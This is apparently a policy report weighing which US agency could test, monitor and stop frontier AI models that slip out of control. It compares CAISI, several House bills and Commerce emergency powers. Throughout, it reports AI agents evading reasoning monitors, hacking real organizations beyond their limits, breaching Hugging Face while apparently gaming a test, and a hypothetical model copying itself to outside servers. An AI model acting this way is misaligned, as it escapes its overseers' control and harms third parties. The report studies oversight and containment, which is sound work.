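AISI considers the main limitation of these results to be that Astra may have known it was in a simulation. It might have attacked more freely because it thought nobody could get hurt, or held back because it thought it was being watched. AISI still thinks Astra could attempt the same behavior outside a simulation. OpenAI reports that in its own tests, Astra was less likely overall than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Both findings could be correct because the two organizations ran different tests, but an agency would have to decide how much weight to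 give each.

Good results are even harder to interpret. After releasing Astra, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not show a model is reliable in every setting. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Testers can look for hidden motives in a model's written reasoning, but OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade this monitoring when told to.

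Tests also become outdated quickly. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported in December that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. A configuration error had given the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and no human or AI defenders were responding to attacks. The result is strong evidence of hacking ability but not proof that the model could defeat a well-defended company (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026)).

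AISI has also found that testers can underestimate a model if they limit its computing budget, and warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). But a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost only $168. For a test like this, an agency would probably spend much more on the people who build it and study the results than on running it.

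### OpenAI's blueprint

In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release. Companies would also have to assess their models for severe risks, including loss of control, and hire outside auditors. Khan objects that the plan relies on methods that do not yet exist. Researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI. There is also no established pool of qualified auditors.

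The blueprint would have CAISI develop the missing methods with AI companies and other experts. Khan accepts that the companies' expertise is necessary but wants the government to publish the methods and have the final say over them. Otherwise, the companies could help decide which results count as dangerous. She also suggests the government could assess models itself instead of building an industry of private auditors, since there are only about five frontier developers.

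AISI's simulations show that an agency can already test for some of the relevant behavior. But nobody has established what rate of simulated attacks should prevent a model's release. OpenAI partly addresses this by proposing that mandatory evaluations begin only after CAISI has enough expertise and staff. This would give CAISI time to prepare but leave the government without mandatory tests in the meantime.

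### Secure computing and facilities

A testing agency needs secure facilities because its tests could cause the kind of incident it is supposed to prevent. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. Agents in a hacking test had taken unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol (Mobile Europe).

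OpenAI said AISI had given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The institute has since tightened controls on internet access and added real-time monitoring. It is also reviewing its tests so that containment does not depend on a model complying with its limits, according to SecurityBrief UK. One drawback of these precautions is that a model without an internet connection may more easily detect that it is being tested.

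In April AISI placed an agent in an isolated environment and found that it could still identify the institute by name, infer who one of its operators was and work out a timeline of some of its research. An agency would also need classified computers for tests that use secret information about weapons. It could build these computers or borrow them from a body such as one of the Energy Department's national laboratories.

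### Incident reports and investigations

An agency can use incident reports to learn about failures that its tests missed and to design better tests. AISI found information from earlier incidents valuable in its simulations of Astra, but it considers spotting entirely new kinds of failure an unsolved problem.

A reporting law would need to define an incident, set a deadline and name the agency that receives reports. The definition could take years. Khan notes that the federal government still has not settled what counts as a reportable incident under its 2022 cyber reporting law. OpenAI's blueprint covers incidents "involving deployed models". If that means models available to customers, companies would not have to report incidents involving models they use only internally.

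Britain is considering requiring reports of near misses as well as serious incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, warns that the duty might apply only to victims, such as operators of essential services, and not to AI companies (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). A hospital could report that an AI agent had entered its network, but only the developer could explain what the agent had been told to do. Investigators would therefore need the power to obtain the developer's logs, question its engineers and rerun the model under controlled conditions.

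### A round-the-clock response desk

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A similar attack on a real company could start and finish overnight, while an agency's staff were at home. The British government has warned that serious incidents involving AI agents could happen too fast for existing response systems to handle, according to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*.

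A response desk would need someone on duty who could judge a report, reach the developer and cloud companies immediately, and warn other possible victims. It could share staff with an existing cyber center, as long as an AI specialist was always on call. Britain's October budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents (Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026)).

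### Legal power to order changes

An agency needs the legal power to make developers act when they reject its advice. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI wants to avoid giving one institution control over every release, and Khan accepts that this is a legitimate concern. But she points out that companies would face the least scrutiny when CAISI was busiest. She suggests extending the deadline for a limited time instead of letting the release go ahead automatically.

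An agency would also need power over how developers use their models internally, including the authority to order them to isolate a model, preserve records or stop a test. Because test results are so uncertain, the agency should have milder options than a complete ban. For example, it could require closer monitoring or cut off a model's internet access while investigating a worrying result.

### The six capacities

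Congress could judge any candidate for the job by asking six questions:

1. **Access:** Can it examine models before release and during internal use, without relying on the developer's goodwill?
2. **Staff:** Does it have enough experts to design tests and judge the results independently?
3. **Secure facilities:** Can it test dangerous models without letting them escape or exposing secrets?
4. **Incidents:** Must developers report failures to it, and can it obtain the evidence to investigate them?
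5. **Response:** Can it assess an emergency and reach the right people at any hour?
6. **Legal power:** Can it order a developer to change, restrict or stop using a model?

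## Could the AI standards center at NIST take the job?

CAISI is the closest the federal government has to a dedicated tester of frontier models, but in its current form it could not take responsibility for loss of control. It tests models that companies agree to share, mostly for hacking and weapons risks. It is not established by statute, and it has no permanent director and a small budget. One bill would establish it in law but give it no power over developers. A more ambitious draft would require developers to report to CAISI but leave enforcement to others.

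### From safety institute to standards center

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that develops measurements and technical standards. Companies mostly follow NIST's standards by choice.

Congress has never passed a law creating the center, so it relies on NIST's general powers. The most relevant comes from section 22A of the NIST Act, added by a 2020 law, which directs NIST to develop voluntary standards and testing methods for AI. Another law lets federal laboratories sign research agreements with companies. None of this requires the Commerce Department to keep testing models for dangerous behavior, and a commerce secretary can change the center's mission without asking Congress.

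Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the center in June 2025. The title of the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called it "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". According to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. The center kept testing models, but its new name dropped the word "safety" and its priorities shifted.

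NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's current mission. The center took that name after President Trump's September order on the term "super intelligence". It is industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing, and it must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". No law ranks these duties, whereas Congress told the FAA, which has a similar mix, to put safety first.

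The mission directs CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" leave room for self-replication, which researchers can demonstrate in a laboratory. CAISI also looks for "covert, malicious behavior", but the mission mentions this only for systems from foreign adversaries. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's focus areas as AI adoption at home, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. The list did not include a developer losing control of its own model.

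### Leadership

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI. It then picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still onboarding, according to Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns lost the job after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic.

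Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, held the post for three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026), the day before OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and CAISI still had no permanent director in November. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the institute in 2024, has reportedly left too, but this is unconfirmed.

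In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the outgoing national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

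Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others thought the move could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, because no law protects the director's job or guarantees publication of the center's results.

### What CAISI has tested

CAISI's access to American models depends on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in 2026. The new agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). CAISI also renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directives. It has tested companies' models for abilities such as offensive hacking and helping to develop weapons, according to SC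 Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*.

Much of what CAISI has published concerns Chinese models. NIST reports that the center evaluated several DeepSeek models in 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and later assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In July, CAISI and Britain's AISI jointly evaluated another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. Anyone can download the weights of these Chinese models, so CAISI can test them without their developers' consent.

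None of CAISI's published evaluations appears to measure whether a model can copy itself or resist shutdown, or to treat autonomy as a separate danger. The center may run such tests privately. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has published a *Frontier AI Trends Report* that tracks how successive models perform on simplified self-replication tasks and has a chapter on loss of control. CAISI's work has become harder to judge since the summer. The Associated Press found that members of Congress began asking in August why the center had stopped releasing its reports on AI systems.

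CAISI has done more relevant work on guidance. The voluntary practices it published with the NSA and CISA in October draw partly on its experience running secure tests, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The three organizations advise developers to watch especially for ways that an agent could copy model weights or run a model without monitoring, and to plant "canaries", digital tripwires that reveal when an agent has gone outside its limits.

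If an incident happens during training, a careless fix could reinforce the behavior or teach the model to hide it, so the recovery advice is for developers to design a fix that avoids both. Under the practices, companies should also share near misses with CAISI and the NSA, and explain what an agent did without instructions and which systems it compromised (National Law Review).

NIST plans further guidance on malfunctions and unintended actions, following a May workshop with more than 400 participants (MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*). CAISI therefore has a reasonable claim to write the standards for controlling AI agents, but it has no power to make developers follow them.

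### Money

Representative Lori Trahan's office refers to CAISI's "current $15M appropriation" in its *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)*, but FedScoop and the Associated Press both give $10 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the center received that amount in fiscal 2026 and in each of the two previous years.

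Either amount is small for a center that must compete with AI companies for staff. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" and that he wanted it to attract experts for temporary "tours of duty". Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thought CAISI would eventually need about $100 million a year. He cited the "loss of control at OpenAI" as evidence that CAISI's work was urgent.

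### H.R. 9363

Obernolte's bipartisan bill, H.R. 9363, would give the center a permanent legal basis in NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, but it had not become law by early December and will lapse in January unless Congress acts.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would require the director to evaluate security measures for AI systems and try to reduce the risk of misuse. It lists threats such as jailbreaks, tampering and model theft, nearly all of which involve a human attacker. The director would also offer developers voluntary tests for risks to national or economic security, including hacking and weapons. These lists are not exhaustive, so the director could add tests for self-replication but would not be required to.

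The bill would also let the center run classified tests and hire up to 15 technical experts at salaries as high as the vice president's. The director could send recommendations straight to the National Security Council. The bill authorizes $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. In committee, Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the center would need.

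The center would have no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority", and its statute would expire after five years. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to, and could not reveal information from a company without that company's consent.

The bill would also bar federal, state and local governments from using information that a company gave the center to regulate the company's related activities. Suppose a developer gave the center records showing that its model had copied itself to outside servers. Even if Congress later gave another agency the power to stop the model, the developer could argue that the agency may not rely on those records. The bill has no exception for emergencies. It is unclear whether the restriction would cover results from the center's own tests.

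### The Great American AI Act draft

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, would give CAISI a much larger role. It would authorize $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and let CAISI collect fees from large developers and their auditors, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. CAISI could also pay technical experts more than the usual federal pay scale allows.

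Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan would need to cover decisions about internal deployment as well as public release. Each developer would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by CAISI, and give it enough access to judge whether the plan is adequate. Trahan's office lists loss of control among the risks these auditors would assess.

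CAISI would receive the audits, along with reports of critical safety incidents. Its direct power would be over the auditors, and it could revoke the license of one that lost its independence or used obsolete methods. The US attorney general and state attorneys general would enforce the developers' duties by seeking court orders or fines of up to $1 million a day. The commerce secretary, rather than CAISI's director, could write rules setting minimum quality standards.

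This arrangement would let CAISI, a small center, draw on private expertise, but it would then depend on auditors paid by the companies they audit. The draft would shield the auditors from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, which would remove one reason to be careful. CAISI would need enough experts of its own to notice a poor audit.

The draft is not a formal bill. Trahan's FRONTIER Act is, but it leaves CAISI out.

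### Would enforcement powers cost CAISI the companies' trust?

The main reason to keep CAISI a standards body is that companies may show it more, and their engineers may speak more freely, if it cannot punish them. Aviation offers some support for this. Pilots send confidential reports of near misses to NASA instead of the FAA, and the FAA generally does not use them to penalize the pilots, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

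But the aviation system works alongside a regulator that can ground a plane, and CAISI has no such regulator to work with on AI. A developer that disliked CAISI's findings could end the agreement or withhold its next model, and a company with something to hide would have the most reason to do so.

CAISI lacks powers of its own, but companies that cooperate with it can still face action from other parts of the government. Anthropic works with the center, and the Commerce Department still imposed the June export controls on Anthropic's models. A developer might reasonably worry that what it tells CAISI will reach officials elsewhere in the department or at the White House.

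Confidentiality is therefore easier to justify for near-miss reports than for access to dangerous models. Congress could protect voluntary reports and still require developers to submit their most capable models for testing. CAISI might get some leverage without a new law, because it has an agreement with the General Services Administration to help evaluate AI for federal buyers. If the government refused to buy untested models, companies would have a commercial reason to cooperate, but not on prototypes that nobody planned to sell.

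### How CAISI measures up

The two proposals would improve CAISI in different ways, as the six capacities show.

| Capacity | CAISI today | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Mandatory access for private auditors, who report to CAISI |
| Staff | About $10 million a year; acting director | $20 million a year; up to 15 experts on higher pay | $100 million a year, plus fees; higher pay for experts |
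| Secure facilities | Leads unclassified tests; works with other agencies | May run classified tests | Shared testing program with the national laboratories |
| Incidents | Voluntary reports | Voluntary information sharing | Mandatory reports to CAISI |
| Response | No public round-the-clock desk | No such requirement | No such requirement |
| Legal power | None over developers | None over developers | CAISI licenses auditors; attorneys general go to court |

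CAISI could become a capable testing center under either proposal if Congress funded it. To make CAISI responsible for loss of control, Congress would also have to name that risk in CAISI's mission, require tests of models in internal use, and staff a response desk. CAISI's director or another official would need the power to issue an emergency order when a test or report revealed an imminent danger.

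That power matters because of the draft's deadlines. A developer would have 24 hours to report an incident that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but 15 days to report any other critical safety incident. If a model copied itself to outside servers and nobody was in immediate danger, CAISI might not hear about it for 15 days. It would then have to ask the attorney general to seek a court order.

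## Should the Commerce Department have the power to stop a model?

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would let the commerce secretary order a company to stop training or using a dangerous AI model. It would also require developers to report loss of control to the Commerce Department. But the secretary could issue an order only if the model threatened mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, and the bill provides very little money for the office that would have to recognize the danger. A revised version may fix some of these problems, but its sponsor had not published the full text by late November.

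### The 2024 Senate bill

In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four other senators introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary.

Developers would have had to test their most capable models before release, using an evaluation that the office designed. The under secretary could then have spent up to 90 days reviewing a model and prohibited its release if the risks were too great. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to ten years.

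The bill listed chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, but not loss of control, and barred the under secretary from requiring evaluations for anything not on the list. A hacking test might have revealed that a model could copy itself to outside servers, but the office could not have blocked a model only because it resisted shutdown. The office would have studied "unforeseen challenges and new risks" every two years, but could only have reported them to Congress.

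The power to prohibit a model would also have applied only when a developer made it available outside the company, so OpenAI's unreleased July prototype would not have needed a review. The bill lapsed two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. Two more members from each party joined them, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and companies in the higher tiers also have all the duties of the lower ones.

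| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report critical safety incidents; publish a report when releasing a new model |
| Large frontier | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire an outside auditor each year; register with Commerce; report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
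| Very large frontier | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed private verifier |

Commerce could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If a company found a way to train an equally dangerous model with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

### Evading control and losing control

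The bill's strongest powers depend on a "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve at least one of three kinds of behavior:

- The model helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, beyond what is publicly available.
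- The model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Evading control is therefore not enough. The self-copying model in the earlier example has clearly evaded its developer's control, but the government would still have to show that the model could foreseeably cause harm on this scale.

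The reporting duty is broader. A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it had good reason to believe one had occurred. These incidents include "loss of control" of a frontier model even if nobody is hurt, whereas California's law counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury. If there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

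However, the bill never defines loss of control. The phrase appears in the list of incidents and in the section on state laws, which refers to "loss of control over a deployed model". One company might report every agent that ignored an instruction, while another might decide the term covers only permanent loss of control and report nothing.

The bill does not expressly let Commerce settle the question by regulation, so under *Loper Bright* a judge would decide what Congress meant. A developer that guessed wrong could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. Congress could avoid this by adding a definition to the bill, such as the European Union's.

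The self-copying model would probably be reportable even without a definition, because unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their removal, also counts as an incident. The developer might argue that Congress meant only human thieves, but the text contains no such limit.

### Private verifiers

As in the June draft of the Great American AI Act, each company in the top tier would hire a licensed independent verification organization. The verifier could see unredacted records, question employees and examine the company's systems. It would report to the company and Commerce at least every six months, and its work would cover internal use as well as public releases. Commerce could order an extra assessment at any time, including after an incident.

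The verifier would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is demanding because it requires estimating both. A model expected to bring enormous medical advances could pass even if it carried a substantial risk of catastrophe.

If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours. That limit is long compared with the five hours GPT-6.2 Astra took to break into a simulated company network.

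### Emergency orders

After a warning from a verifier or anyone else, the secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's training, release or internal use of a model. The risk would have to be "present or impending". An order would go through up to four stages:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this step if the danger is too urgent.
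2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. The secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. If the danger continues, the secretary can make a written finding and issue a final order lasting 90 days. Each renewal, for up to another 90 days, requires a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then in the D.C. Circuit. The order stays in force unless a court suspends it.

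A company that violated an order could be fined up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Orders could be narrow. For example, the secretary might cut off a model's internet access but still let the developer's safety researchers study it.

An order would normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by slightly retraining the model.

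The strongest argument against these orders is that one political appointee could shut down a company's main product for weeks before any court considered the evidence. Judges could hear only constitutional claims until there was a final order. If a provisional order expired, the developer might never get a ruling on whether the order was justified.

But if judges could suspend a provisional order in its first few days, a dangerous model might start running again during the court case. The bill offers some protection against abuse. The secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts and would have to send Congress a copy of each order within three days.

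#### No other federal agency could act

The bill would make these orders the "exclusive means" for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's use of a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Other laws could authorize such a restriction only if they expressly mentioned this section of the bill. A developer could sue to block any order that broke this rule.

This would protect companies from conflicting orders and stop officials from using another statute to avoid the bill's procedures. For instance, if Commerce wanted to repeat its June export controls on Anthropic's models because of an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to use an emergency order. The FBI could still investigate a crime, because it would be acting for a different reason.

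The danger is that the secretary might refuse to act. Homeland Security or the Energy Department might have better evidence about a model, but neither could restrict it on these grounds. Even the president could only press the secretary to issue an order, or replace the secretary with someone who would.

#### Copies outside the company

An emergency order could make the developer of the self-copying model stop running the original, but it could not make the three cloud companies delete the copies. The order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly helped them continue the restricted activity.

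The secretary could require the developer to help track down the copies before it used the original again. But the secretary would have to lift the order once the developer's own activities no longer presented an imminent catastrophic risk, even if some copies were still missing.

### An office created in one line

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would do most of the routine work, including writing the rules, licensing the verifiers and reviewing developers' incident reports. Critics object that the bill creates the post in a single line of its definitions section, without establishing an office, authorizing a budget or providing special powers to hire technical experts. The bill's only fees would cover the cost of registering developers.

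The June discussion draft assigned similar work to CAISI, with $100 million a year. Under the July bill, the new under secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of regulations and build a confidential reporting system. Congress could still fund the office in its yearly spending bills, and the secretary could lend it staff from elsewhere in the department, but neither would have to.

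The secretary would choose the under secretary without a Senate vote, although the Senate confirms the department's other under secretaries. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary about emergency orders but could ignore the advice, so the person most likely to understand the technical evidence could not issue or prevent an order.

Even so, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he noted that it still had flaws, according to Capitol Releases.

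### The July breach under the FRONTIER Act

OpenAI would almost certainly have been in the bill's top tier. The bill also applies to models that a company uses only internally, so it would have covered OpenAI's research prototype if the prototype's training had passed the computing threshold.

The effect of the reporting duty would have depended on how OpenAI interpreted the early signs. One of its teams noticed around 26 May that agents had reached the internet without permission. If that counted as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 29 May, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Commerce could then have ordered a verifier to investigate.

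But if OpenAI had seen the May activity as ordinary misalignment, the 72 hours might not have started until 20 July, when it found the stolen credentials. By then the attack had been over for a week. Hugging Face could have filed its own report earlier, because the bill accepts reports from the public, but the under secretary would not have had to review it.

An emergency order would have been harder to justify. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the behaviors the bill lists, but copying four private code repositories caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

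The secretary could have argued that many companies rely on Hugging Face, so the agents might have gone on to tamper with software used around the world. OpenAI could have replied that the agents were only trying to cheat on a test. This reply might have failed because the bill's standard is foreseeable harm, regardless of the agents' goal. The secretary would still have needed evidence to support a very large damage estimate, probably within hours.

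OpenAI was already shutting down the models responsible by the time it told the public. An order could still have covered the version OpenAI had overlooked until 29 July. If the secretary had found that restarting the models would pose an imminent catastrophic risk, OpenAI would also have needed to satisfy Commerce before resuming work, instead of deciding for itself.

Better containment might have prevented the attack. After the breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. A binding containment standard would apply to a test before anything went wrong, while an emergency order requires someone to notice the danger first.

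### Trahan's November revision

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill. The bill would put a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary in charge of the work, require developers to report near misses, and let the government issue corrective orders. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues.

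Near-miss reports would help in a case like the May activity, because OpenAI would have had less reason to wait until it was sure it had lost control. Corrective orders could be even more useful. The original bill allows narrow restrictions, but only when a catastrophe is imminent. If Commerce could order repairs earlier, it could make a developer fix a leaky test environment without having to predict $1 billion in damage.

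How much this would help depends on when officials could issue a corrective order and whether a developer could delay it in court. Neither is clear from the summary. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Senate confirmation would let senators question the nominee about conflicts of interest and technical experience. It could also leave the post empty for months, since a Democratic Senate would have to approve President Trump's choice. Congress could reduce that risk by naming a career official to act in the meantime.

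### Should a judge decide?

Anthropic's draft bill would also give Commerce a central role, but the department would ask a judge to decide whether to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act first and sends the dispute to court later.

Anthropic's approach would make it harder for an administration to punish a company it disliked, because officials would have to convince someone outside the executive branch. Anthropic itself was subject to Commerce's export controls in June.

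The drawback of requiring a court order is delay. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes without hearing from the other side, but government lawyers would first need to prepare evidence that a judge without technical training could understand, and they might have to do so at night while a model was spreading. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the secretary stop a model for a few days and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer.

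Another bill, the American AI Security Act, would have Commerce write the rules and the NSA review models. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days to examine a model before release and could extend the review by another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

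Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, which is a reasonable objection to relying on the FRONTIER Act's verifiers. But the reviews he proposes would test for hacking and weapons capabilities, not loss of control, and would come too late if a model escaped during internal use.

The next Congress will have more proposals to consider. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline of one on 30 November. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of a SAFE AI Act the same month.

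### The fight over state laws

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the June draft's limits on state laws drew more opposition than any other provision. The FRONTIER Act narrowed those limits. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure of catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets.

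States could still enforce laws that apply to everyone, so California could probably continue its nuisance case against OpenAI. They could also regulate companies that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal incident reports and sue developers that broke the reporting rules.

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wants a consistent national approach. He argued at a December panel that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for smaller businesses (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That argument is weaker here, because few small businesses can afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion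 through 2035. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about faster AI adoption and is not specific to this bill.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, told the same panel that states had acted because Congress had not. He objected to the June draft's proposal to override state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". The July bill sets no end date, so his objection applies even more strongly to it. But Fiefia also thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and a model copying itself between data centers would be a good example.

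Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Trahan's revision moves in this direction by setting a federal floor that would override weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place. Representative Ted Lieu, who is about to join the House Democratic leadership, has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling, Broadband Breakfast reported.

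A floor would still lead to disputes about which laws are stronger. If a state required reports within 24 hours, but only when someone had been injured, its deadline would be stricter than the FRONTIER Act's but its definition of a reportable incident would be narrower. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide such cases. Congress could let Commerce make the comparison, or treat each state requirement separately.

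For loss of control, a federal minimum that states can exceed is safer than a ban on state rules, at least until Commerce has a working office. If the new under secretary had no staff to read incident reports, California's emergency officials might still learn about a serious escape.

The politics are harder, and Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes by the end of November. In its March 2026 framework, the White House asks Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" and opposes a new federal body to regulate AI broadly, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). Giving the work to an existing department might address the objection to a new body, but a federal floor would not satisfy the demand to override state laws, because states could still set stricter rules.

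### Promoting an industry and policing it

Commerce has some clear advantages. It already contains CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which restricts exports of sensitive technology, and its June controls showed that it could act quickly.

But the department's basic mission is to promote American business, which includes helping AI companies sell their products abroad. An emergency order could cost one of those companies billions of dollars and help its foreign competitors. Unlike the law Congress passed for the FAA, the FRONTIER Act does not establish which goal comes first.

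Commerce's record on chip exports shows how this conflict can work. By May 2026 the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues. The buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping the H200, one of its advanced AI chips, to China.

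These approvals followed the Trump administration's decision to allow H200 sales, so they don't show that Commerce ignored the president's policy. Another department would have faced the same pressure from the White House.

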